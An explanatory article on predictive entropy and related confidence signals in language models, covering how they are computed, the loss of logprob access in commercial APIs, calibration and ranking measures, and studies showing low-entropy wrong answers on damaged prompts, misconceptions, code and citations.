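# Predictive entropy as a confidence signal in language models, and its failures on damaged prompts

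## What predictive entropy measures

Predictive entropy measures how widely a language model spreads probability over its possible next words or answers. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one option and high when the probability is spread across many. Developers and researchers often read a low value as confidence, and use it to decide which answers to accept, check or withhold. Claude Shannon introduced the quantity in 1948 as a measure of the uncertainty in any probability distribution.

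Reading entropy as confidence is risky when the prompt is damaged, because entropy is calculated from the model's distribution given the text it received, not the text the user meant to send. If a question is missing a fact, the model may spread its probability over many answers, and the higher entropy warns of a problem. But entropy can stay low if the model settles on one guess at the missing fact and answers as if the user had supplied it.

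### From tokens to entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text such as a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes the text so far, scores every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The software then picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Lowering a setting called temperature favours the most probable token, and raising it makes the others more likely to be picked.

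Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the probabilities of the possible tokens. The entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The term −log pᵢ measures how surprising token i would be, and the sum weights each surprise by the token's probability. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

If a model gives four possible tokens the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, its entropy is about 0.17 nats. If each token instead had probability 0.25, the entropy would be 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is about 1.2 in the first case and exactly 4 in the second. Entropy is sensitive to the tail of the distribution. In the first case, the three unlikely tokens hold only 3% of the probability but contribute 0.14 of the 0.17 nats.

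High entropy can mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the text could reasonably continue in many ways. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate this with two prompts about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only a few continuations are right, so a spread-out distribution suggests the model has not learned something (epistemic uncertainty). After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so even a perfect model would have high entropy (aleatoric uncertainty). To separate the two kinds in ordinary text, Ahdritz and colleagues compared small models with much larger ones from the same family. The tokens where the small model was uncertain and the large one nearly certain tended to be dates, people and specific technical vocabulary. Entropy alone does not separate the two kinds, so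 it works best as a confidence signal when a question has one right answer that can be worded in only a few ways.

### One number for a whole answer

Most answers have more than one token, so a single score has to combine many entropy values. The exact quantity is the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines it as the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over answers the model generates, and defines a matching quantity for each step. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, the total entropy is the sum of the expected entropies at each step.

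Nobody can list all possible answers of any length, so in practice people take one generated answer and average the entropies along it. For an answer of T tokens the mean token entropy is

H_mean = (1/T) Σ H_t

where H_t is the entropy at step t. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, uses this formula, and it has an obvious convenience: long and short answers end up on the same scale. The cost is dilution. Consider an answer of 200 tokens with 0.02 nats at every step. Its mean is 0.020. Now let one token be a real toss-up between four options, at 1.39 nats. The mean becomes (199 × 0.02 + 1.39) / 200, or about 0.027. If that token is the number on which the whole answer depends, the average has all but erased the one place where the model was undecided. Ahdritz and colleagues make a related observation: it is often possible to find a single token at which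 a model commits to an output about which it is uncertain.

Other ways of combining the values also have problems. In the same example, the sum rises from 4.00 to 5.37 nats, but an answer 68 tokens longer with no high-entropy token would show about the same rise. The maximum rises from 0.02 to 1.39, which is what a user would want here, but it would rise just as much if the model split its probability evenly between four harmless ways to begin a sentence. For short factual answers, it is often best to measure entropy at the answer token itself, if that token can be identified.

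Even then, low entropy at the answer token can mislead when the model has written out its reasoning first. By the time the model reaches the final number, the preceding text has usually determined it, so the entropy measures only the uncertainty that remains given that reasoning. Another run might reason differently and reach a different number with equally low entropy.

### Five signals that pass for confidence

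A language model's "confidence" can mean any of several quantities, and experiments that measure different ones can give different results on the same prompt.

| Signal | What it is computed from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy of the next token | The whole distribution at one step, or its mean over steps | Token probabilities, one run |
| Token confidence | The probability of the tokens the model produced, usually averaged | Probabilities of those tokens only, one run |
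| Answer entropy | The shares of different whole answers when the same prompt is run repeatedly | Text only, several runs |
| Semantic entropy | The same shares, after grouping answers with the same meaning | Text, several runs and a test for sameness of meaning; some versions also use token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes when asked | Text only, one run |

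Token confidence and entropy are usually correlated, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose the top token has probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats if one other token has the remaining probability, but 2.65 nats if fifty other tokens have 0.01 each. In both cases, token confidence is 0.5 if the model produces the top token.

A variant is common in multiple-choice tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, take the scores of the option tokens alone, rescale them to add up to one, and use the probability of the selected option as the model's internal confidence. This is sensible when the model is certain to pick one of the options, but it needs more care when the question has lost information. If a model puts 0.90 on a token that would begin a refusal, 0.097 on option A and 0.001 on each of B, C and D, rescaling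 raises A to 0.97. The model then appears almost sure of A, although it was about to decline.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meanings of answers, ignoring differences in wording. Suppose a model is asked to name an upholstered seat for several people and gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.5 each. The token entropy is 0.69 nats, although both words give the same answer. Grouped together, they form one meaning with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is 0. Grouping can never raise entropy, because the entropy over answers equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning.

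There is more than one way to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues sample five responses, use a second model to judge which of them mean the same, and add up the sequence probabilities within each group; the estimate is then the average of −log p over the groups. Mudgal also draws five samples but simply counts them, which needs no token probabilities. For groups with shares q₁, q₂ and so on, the counted version is

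H_semantic = −Σ q_c log q_c

Five samples give only a coarse estimate of semantic entropy, ranging from 0 when all five answers agree to log 5, or 1.61 nats, when all five differ. An estimate of 0 is weaker evidence of certainty than it looks, because a model that assigns probability 0.9 to its most likely answer will give that answer five times in a row in 59% of trials.

Mudgal's results show that token entropy and semantic entropy can differ widely on the same task. In 32 of 35 combinations of small models and test sets, the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits whether the answers were right or wrong. In one case the model produced the option letter D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, while five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. A token with a probability above 0.999 would lose out in three of five samples about once in a hundred million trials, so the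 two figures cannot describe the same distribution. The run that gave the token entropy must have differed in some way from the runs that gave the samples. The example is therefore better evidence that researchers should record exactly where they measure than that a model can be both certain and undecided about the same token.

Stated confidence differs more from predictive entropy, since the model generates it as text. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open models to rate their answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the models' internal probabilities on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. It was 0.483 between averages for whole combinations of task, model and prompt, but those averages don't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. The correlation across questions was low partly because smaller models' ratings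 clustered around 8 or 10 and so varied too little to distinguish one question from another.

### What the calculation costs, and who can make it

Token entropy is attractive largely for practical reasons. A model already computes the next-token distribution to write its answer, so calculating the entropy adds only one sum per step. It takes a single run of the model and requires no further training or reference answers, which are not yet available when the model is in use. Semantic entropy takes several times as much computation. In one typical configuration of Mudgal's system, which drew five samples and passed doubtful questions to a larger model, a query took about 640 tokens, compared with 30 to 120 for a plain answer.

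The practical obstacle to computing predictive entropy is access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read the full distribution at every step. Users of commercial models depend on what the provider's interface returns, usually the logarithms of the token probabilities ("logprobs"). In 2026, the newest commercial models return less than their predecessors did.

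OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for September 3, 2026 states that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, does not support log probabilities. For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that these three can still return token probabilities when they answer without reasoning. The restriction predates the GPT-6 family. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted token probabilities as a light confidence signal for classification labels reports that they arrived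 normally with reasoning switched off but came back empty when the output also had to follow a fixed format.

Google moved in the same direction within about a year. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and recommended them for building more reliable applications. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the platform had begun to reject requests for log probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. Users reported different results for the older Gemini 2.5. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash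 still returned them, while a user in the other thread found that 2.5 had stopped too.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes the layer that lets developers send requests to Claude models in OpenAI's format, lists the log-probability fields as ignored. A program that requests log-probabilities receives no error, only an ordinary answer without them.

Interfaces that return token probabilities return them only for the most probable tokens. A request in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* obtains the top 20 at each step from GPT-4.1 nano, an older OpenAI model, and the reference pages of LangChain, a software library for building on language models, give a range of 1 to 20 for Google's interface. Twenty tokens are plenty when the model is nearly certain, but less adequate otherwise. If the top 20 hold 95% of the probability and the other 5% is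 spread evenly over a thousand tokens, a calculation from the top 20 omits about 0.50 nats, three times the entropy of the 0.97 example. If the user rescales the 20 probabilities to add up to one, the result can never exceed log 20, or 3.00 nats, however evenly the model spreads its probability.

Signals that need only text are still available on every interface, with small obstacles. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request, so five samples take five requests. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, so its users can sample repeatedly but cannot adjust how much the answers vary. Much of the evidence on token entropy comes from open-weight models, and users of leading commercial models often cannot check whether it holds for those models.

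### Calibration, ranking quality and abstention

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers: of all the answers that a model gives with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

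ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the total. Zero is perfect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models, those with further training to follow requests, had an average error of 0.287, against 0.191 for the base models.

This test does not apply directly to entropy, because entropy is not a probability. A value of 0.4 nats does not specify how often the answer should be right. One must first convert it to a probability, for instance by measuring how often answers at each entropy level were correct on a labelled set. Zhang and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their calibration results for this reason.

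Ranking quality avoids the difficulty because it depends only on the order of the scores. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Suppose three correct answers have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 nats, and two wrong answers have entropies of 0.5 and 1.2 nats. Five of the six correct-wrong pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

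A model can have a perfect AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. If it assigns 0.90 to every correct answer and 0.89 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident if half its answers are wrong. If it instead assigns 0.5 to every answer and is right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores are useless for choosing between answers.

Cao and colleagues use the word calibration in another sense. They call a model entropy calibrated when the entropy of its own generations equals its log loss on human text, the average surprise it assigns to what people wrote. They found that in base models the entropy per step rises away from the log loss as a generation gets longer, while instruction tuning lowers entropy and leaves the largest models with too little. Whether an entropy value is unusual can therefore depend on the model and the position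 in the text, so a threshold taken from a different model or a different length of answer has no clear meaning.

Most uses of entropy end in a decision, which requires a threshold. One such decision is abstention, which means declining to answer or replying that the information is insufficient. A system can impose abstention from outside the model by delivering only the answers whose entropy falls below a threshold and withholding the rest or passing them to a person or a stronger model. A stricter threshold withholds more answers and, if the ranking is good, makes the delivered ones more accurate. Setting the threshold requires labeled examples. Mudgal used 15 held-out examples per test set and set the threshold at the average entropy of those the small model answered correctly. This method is simple, but it sends a fair share of correct answers to the larger model, since some of them necessarily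 have above-average entropy. It also fails when the token entropies are all close to zero, because the threshold is then close to zero too.

A model can also abstain on its own by replying that a question is unanswerable. If it puts nearly all its probability on that reply, it has low entropy and is behaving well. Anyone who tests entropy on damaged prompts therefore has to separate confident answers from confident abstentions before interpreting the average.

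### Entropy given the prompt as received

Let x be the complete prompt, Z the piece of content that goes missing, and x′ the damaged prompt that remains. Let Y be the answer. A predictor that reasons consistently about the gap will consider each possible value z of the missing content, work out the answer for that value, and weight the result by how probable the value is:

p(y | x′) = Σ p(z | x′) p(y | z, x′)

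The sum runs over all values of z. Statisticians use the same mixture when they fill gaps in survey data by multiple imputation. The result depends on the first factor, the distribution of guesses about what is missing.

The entropy of the answer cannot exceed the joint entropy of the answer and the missing content together, and the joint entropy splits into two parts. This gives the inequality

H(Y | x′) ≤ H(Z | x′) + H(Y | Z, x′)

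The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the missing content. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if the missing content were known. H(Y | x′) is also at least H(Y | Z, x′), because knowing Z cannot increase uncertainty on average. If the predictor has one strong guess about Z, then H(Z | x′) is close to zero and the upper and lower limits are nearly equal. The entropy of the answer is then about what it would be if the guessed content were in the prompt, whether or not the guess is correct.

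Suppose someone has deleted the speed from a school problem about how long a train takes to cover 180 kilometres at a steady speed. One model puts 0.9 on 60 km/h, perhaps because textbook trains so often travel at that speed, and 0.05 each on 90 and 45 km/h. If it makes no arithmetic errors, it answers three hours with probability 0.9, and two hours and four hours with probability 0.05 each, so its entropy is 0.39 nats. A second model treats ten speeds as equally likely and reaches ten different answers, so its entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. A system with an entropy limit of 0.5 nats delivers the first model's answer and withholds the second's, although both models lack the same fact. If the original speed was 120 km/h, the first model's most likely answer is wrong despite its low entropy.

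This is filling in, which means answering a damaged prompt as if a guessed version of the missing content had been given. It is not always a fault. If the question were whether the journey takes longer than an hour, all three of the first model's guesses would lead to "yes". The entropy of the answer would be zero although the speed was still uncertain, and the confidence would be reasonable as long as the guesses covered the realistic speeds. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the uncertainty about Z that would remain after learning the answer, which in this case is all the uncertainty about Z.

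The argument describes a coherent predictor, one whose probabilities for the damaged prompt equal the weighted average of its probabilities for the completed versions. Actual language models may not meet this condition, because a model computes its distributions for x′ and for each completed prompt in separate runs, and training does not force them to be consistent. A model also need not represent the missing speed explicitly. The mixture shows that a perfectly coherent predictor can have low entropy on a damaged prompt, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model's low entropy arises this way.

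Coherence does support one general expectation. Removing information cannot lower entropy on average:

H(Y | X′) ≥ H(Y | X′, Z)

The capital X′ indicates an average over prompts and over the values of the missing content. In a single case, the entropy can still fall when content is removed. Suppose a prompt contains a sentence that makes the obvious answer certain in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth makes two answers equally likely. With the sentence, the entropy is 0 in the first nine cases and 0.69 nats in the tenth, an average of 0.07. Without it, the predictor assigns 0.95 to the obvious answer and 0.05 to the other, an entropy of 0.20 in every case. The average rises from 0.07 to 0.20, but in the tenth case, where the sentence mattered most, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so the model looks more certain with less information.

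The average also weights each possibility for the missing content by the predictor's own probability for it. Experimenters do not select prompts by those probabilities. They may well prefer prompts in which the deleted fact was surprising, because those make a harder test, and such a set over-represents cases like the tenth. A fall in average entropy on a chosen set of damaged prompts would therefore not prove that a model is incoherent. The theorem also does not guarantee that damage to a particular prompt will raise entropy.

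### Removal, garbling and falsification

A prompt can be damaged in three ways, and the distribution of guesses about the original content differs for each. In the train problem, that content is the speed, say 60 km/h.

- **Removal** deletes the information. The train covers 180 kilometres "at a steady speed". The model has only the surrounding text and its general experience of such problems to go on, so entropy depends on how strongly those favour one value. A blank or a marker may show where the speed stood. Without one, the sentence can read as complete, and the model has less reason to abstain.
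- **Garbling** leaves the information in place but corrupts its form, through misspelling, scrambled characters or noise. "At 6o km/hr" is easy to repair and "at #0 km/h" is not. The damaged text still counts as evidence about the original, and the uncertainty that remains depends on how many readings fit it.
- **Falsification** puts something false in place of the information. The train now travels at 90 km/h, and the problem is complete, consistent and wrong. A model that takes the prompt at its word has no gap to fill. It puts nearly all its probability on the false value, and its entropy can be as low as on the intact prompt.

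Entropy is most likely to reveal damage when the damaged prompt is consistent with several possible originals. A false statement can create that ambiguity only if it contradicts the rest of the prompt or something the model learned in training. In a question about travel time, an incorrect speed of 9,000 km/h might raise entropy, but an incorrect speed of 90 km/h contradicts nothing, and two hours is the correct answer to the question the model received.

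## How well entropy identifies wrong answers on intact prompts

Entropy also fails on intact prompts, and how often depends on the task. On trivia questions, a randomly chosen correct answer has lower token entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one roughly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In a study of four code models, the range was 52% to 64%. On questions that invite a popular misconception, the figure is close to 50%, the rate expected by chance.

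### From self-evaluation to semantic entropy

Much of the case for trusting a model's own probabilities comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. The probability it gave to "True", called P(True), served as the confidence score. P(True) differs from entropy, but both rely on a model's probabilities carrying information about whether its answer is right.

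Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, instead introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. They grouped the answers by meaning using a second model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers went into the same group if each followed from the other.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They aimed to detect only confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. They did not claim to detect falsehoods that a model has learned and repeats every time.

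### Trivia questions and arithmetic

Both methods have since become standard baselines. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of estimating uncertainty, including P(True), mean token entropy and semantic entropy. It tested small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on datasets that included TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The table gives the ranking quality (AUROC) of the two entropies when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

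| Model | TriviaQA, token entropy | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | GSM8K, token entropy | GSM8K, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.376 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.433 | 0.511 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.581 | 0.769 | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.590 | 0.814 | 0.506 | 0.604 |

On trivia, semantic entropy is useful for every model, while token entropy ranges from weak to very good. The Llama results are consistent with these models varying their wording a good deal, because grouping answers by meaning removes that variation. On Qwen3-4B, token entropy does better and takes less compute. One possible reason is that semantic entropy computed from a few samples takes only a few distinct values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. P(True) is less dependable than either. It reached 0.86 on Qwen3-4B, the best result for that model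 on TriviaQA, but only 0.52 and 0.49 on the two Llama models.

The AUROC of 0.376 on arithmetic is poor evidence about entropy on arithmetic in general, because it comes from a model that was almost always wrong. Taken at face value, it would mean that wrong answers tend to have lower entropy than right ones, and entropy could not pick out the model's few correct answers. A model of this size can rarely solve a word problem without working it out. Qwen3-1.7B's error rate, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds, was about 98%, which suggests that only around one answer in fifty was right. The AUROC therefore depends on a small number of correct answers, some of which may be lucky guesses, and Ou and colleagues give it a margin of about 0.05 either way.

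When the models reasoned before answering, ranking scores averaged over models and methods rose by 33% on GSM8K and by 4.5% on TriviaQA. Part of that gain may reflect more correct answers, because two of the three ranking measures in the average rise with accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, reasoning first lowered the scores by about 2%. Without reasoning, semantic entropy on HumanEval was between 0.47 and 0.55 for all four small models.

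### Programs that fail with low entropy

Code is a hard case because the model assigns probabilities to tokens, while correctness depends on what the finished program does. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, give an example from CodeLlama in which the task was to compare every pair of elements in a list. One program did so and passed its tests, while another compared only neighbouring elements and failed. Both had about the same average token confidence. The faulty program is fluent code and need not contain any low-probability tokens.

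They tested four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and checked whether each program passed its test suite. Entropy averaged over the generated code had an AUROC of 0.615 to 0.639 on HumanEval+, which has 164 tasks, and 0.524 to 0.629 on MBPP+, which has 378 introductory tasks. None of the 17 measures taken during or after generation exceeded 0.70 on any model, and the best measure varied with the model and test set.

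Averaging entropy over a whole program could hide a single uncertain step, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, these values also overlapped heavily between passing and failing programs. Entropy at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, usually did no better. Its score reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, but was between 0.47 and 0.60 on MBPP+.

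A practical test is to keep only the programs with the lowest entropy and check whether a larger share of them pass. On MBPP+, keeping the lowest-entropy quarter of QwenCoder's programs raised the pass rate from 65.9% to 79%. OpenCoder, which had the highest pass rate on that test set, gained almost nothing from the same selection. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that rely heavily on software libraries, none of the programs in the lowest-entropy tenth passed for either CodeLlama or QwenCoder. A random tenth would have contained about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder. These models passed only 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks overall, so a single recurring fault in low-entropy programs could explain much of the shortfall.

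Recalibration corrected the scale of the scores but left them barely more accurate than a constant prediction. Rathnasuriya and Yang first converted each entropy H to e^(−H) and treated the result as the probability that a program passes. They then fitted a curve that mapped entropy to the observed pass rate. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, this lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.345 to 0.247. Predicting the overall pass rate for every program would have scored about 0.248.

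### Invented facts, citations and refusals

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report a more favourable result on a different problem. They put 200 questions to four open models. Half the questions had checkable answers, and half had none because they concerned invented people, fictional diseases, fabricated papers or future events. Mean token entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. This figure is not comparable with the TriviaQA results because it does not measure how well entropy separates right from wrong answers.

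They also measured how much entropy helps someone who can check only some of the answers. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking the 10% with the highest entropy raised this to 81.7%, and checking 30% raised it to 90.2%. If the checker had picked answers at random and corrected every error found, the expected figures would have been about 78.2% and 83.1%. Picking the longest answers gave 79.2% and 87.6%. Entropy therefore beats answer length by about 2.5 percentage points at both levels, a real but modest gain for a signal that requires access to token probabilities.

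The direction of the effect is less clear than the averages suggest. According to one figure caption in the paper, plausible fabrications have high entropy, but according to another, fabricated responses have lower entropy than genuine ones. The captions probably refer to different types of question, and Mason and Anand identify citations as a type on which the effect reverses. To invent a citation, a model needs only a likely surname, a year and a familiar kind of title, which are easy to produce. A real citation contains particular details that the model may not have fully memorized, so its entropy is higher. A filter that flags high entropy would flag the genuine references and miss the invented ones. Mason and Anand give no separate AUROC for citations, so the size of the reversal is unknown. Their remedy is to look up each reference in a database, which raised overall accuracy from 90.2%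 to 91.8% with the 30% budget.

Refusals cause a different problem because, as Mason and Anand point out, a confident refusal has the same low entropy as a confident factual answer. As models get better at declining unanswerable questions, their entropy on those questions falls into the same range as on easy ones, so entropy separates the two groups less well. A test on unanswerable questions can therefore show entropy becoming a less useful signal when the only change is that the model has become more honest.

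### The claim that entropy is flat

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, claims that token entropy gives no information about whether an answer is right in any language model with fixed weights. The main evidence comes from testing gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,000 problems from each of three sets. Accuracy was 95.0% on GSM8K, 81.9% on competition problems of medium difficulty and 61.8% on the hardest competition problems, while mean entropy was 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats respectively. Accuracy varied by 33 percentage points across the sets, but mean entropy varied by only 0.019 nats.

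A sample of 3,000 problems is large enough to measure those averages well, but the averages do not show whether entropy identifies wrong answers. A useful confidence signal has to rank one answer above another, and Gamal Eldin compares only whole sets, not the right and wrong answers within a set. The limit for calling entropy flat, fixed in advance at a range of 0.10 nats, is also generous. Suppose correct solutions averaged 0.16 nats in every set and wrong ones 0.41, a gap that could make entropy an excellent signal. The easiest set would then average 0.17 nats and the hardest 0.26, and the range of about 0.08 nats would still count as flat.

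The actual difference between the easiest and hardest sets was 0.014 nats. If the sets differed only in how many answers were wrong, that would imply a small gap, about 0.04 nats, between right and wrong answers. But GSM8K solutions are also mostly everyday prose with some arithmetic, while competition solutions contain long stretches of algebra in which each line largely determines the next. Low entropy in the algebra could offset higher entropy at the steps where the model makes mistakes, and averaging over a long solution dilutes those steps. The data are not enough to tell whether the gap is small or whether these differences hide a larger one.

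In a separate and much smaller experiment, Gamal Eldin gave three Llama models 18 physics and mathematics tasks at a temperature of 0.1. The gpt-4o-mini test used the provider's default sampling settings. The tasks were divided equally into three categories. The easiest were textbook problems, such as finding the period of a pendulum after its length is quadrupled. Others changed a law of nature, and the hardest asked for derivations in settings such as a spacetime with two dimensions of time. The largest model solved all six textbook problems, four of the tasks with a changed law and one of the hardest tasks, while its mean entropy stayed between 0.091 and 0.103 nats across the categories.

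Six tasks per category are too few to establish that entropy is the same across categories. For the smallest model, the first two categories differed by 0.022 nats. The reported spread gives a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.13 nats for that difference, so the data are also consistent with a difference larger than the chosen limit. Gamal Eldin's high p-values mean only that the test detected no difference.

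The low temperature can hide differences too. If the software applies it before recording the probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.98 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09 nats. Gamal Eldin calls this setting the most conservative test, but it could shrink the differences the test is meant to detect. A rerun at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 partly answers this objection. The ratio of mean entropy between the altered-law and textbook tasks stayed between 0.90 and 1.15, so temperature alone does not explain the flat averages.

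The theoretical argument that entropy cannot indicate error also has a gap. Gamal Eldin proves that entropy depends only on the model's weights, the temperature and the text so far, with no term for error. But whether the model's answer is right also depends on its weights and the text, and two quantities that depend on the same things can be strongly correlated even if neither appears in the formula for the other. Qwen3-4B's AUROC of 0.825 on TriviaQA is a counterexample to the general claim. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion, still important in practice, that mean entropy over a whole solution is a poor guide to a model's relative accuracy on different kinds of problems.

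### Misconceptions and other confident errors

Common misconceptions are the clearest case of wrong answers with low entropy. Language models are trained to predict what people write, so if people often write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model may learn to give "Sydney" a high probability. Suppose it gives Sydney 0.95 and Canberra 0.05. Its entropy is 0.20 nats, the same as if the probabilities were swapped, because the formula doesn't take into account which answer each probability belongs to. Sampling doesn't help much either, since five samples would all be "Sydney" in 77% of trials, giving a semantic entropy of 0.

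TruthfulQA tests for errors of this kind with 817 questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare signals on four models. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52 on all four. Semantic entropy did slightly better, at 0.55 to 0.60, with 0.58 on Qwen2-7B. On three standard question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on Qwen2-7B, so the model's output probabilities could identify wrong answers when the questions were not chosen to attract misconceptions. Cho and colleagues explain the TruthfulQA results the same way. The model confidently asserts the wrong answer, so its output probabilities reflect what it has learned to say, whether or not it is true.

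The experimental design probably makes entropy look a little worse than it would in use. Cho and colleagues scored correct and incorrect answers supplied by the data set, not answers the models had written themselves. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's own answers to a question vary, so it is not well suited to choosing between two supplied answers. The figure of 0.58 is therefore good evidence that entropy is not good at detecting misconceptions, but a less exact estimate of how often it would miss one in ordinary use.

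The same experiments suggest that some of the missing information is in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of these four models. The probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94. However, the probes needed labelled examples, and one trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on most other question sets.

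Models can make confident errors even on questions they can answer correctly, so a confident error does not always reflect a misconception. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again after a short framing text. One version sounded like a child who needed help with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. The questions themselves were intact, but the framing led the models to answer some of them incorrectly.

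For each model, Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold, so a method that flags only uncertain answers would have missed them, even with the threshold tuned on the same kind of data. This held whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy.

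These errors do not appear to be random. For the Mistral model on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either framing did so under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Some questions seem to lead a model into a confident error under quite different framings. The study shows that a model can give a wrong answer with low entropy even when it has learned the right one. It is not evidence about misconceptions, because it selected questions whose answers the models had learned, and Simhi and colleagues leave cases where a model has learned a falsehood to later work.

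### What instruction tuning does to entropy

Most people use instruction-tuned models, and the tuning tends to lower entropy on both right and wrong answers. In the framing experiments, about 20% of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and at least 0.9 in the tuned version. Simhi and colleagues found a similar shift in the Llama and Gemma models.

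Entropy can fall across all answers without becoming a worse signal, because ranking quality depends only on the order of the scores. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested this by comparing base and tuned versions of two code models on MBPP+. In OpenCoder, tuning cut the mean entropy of failing programs from 0.475 to 0.240, and the entropy of passing programs fell by a comparable amount. AUROC rose only from 0.49 to 0.52, and the 95% interval for the change included zero. The entropy of DeepSeekCoder's failing programs also fell, but its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57, a change unlikely to be due to chance. Its failing programs tended to have lower entropy than its passing ones before tuning, and higher entropy after.

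The OpenCoder result also counts against an argument that Mason and Anand make for entropy. They reason that a model can learn to sound confident in its text, but that ordinary training cannot lower the entropy of its wrong answers without making them more accurate. Tuning halved the entropy of OpenCoder's failing programs without making them correct.

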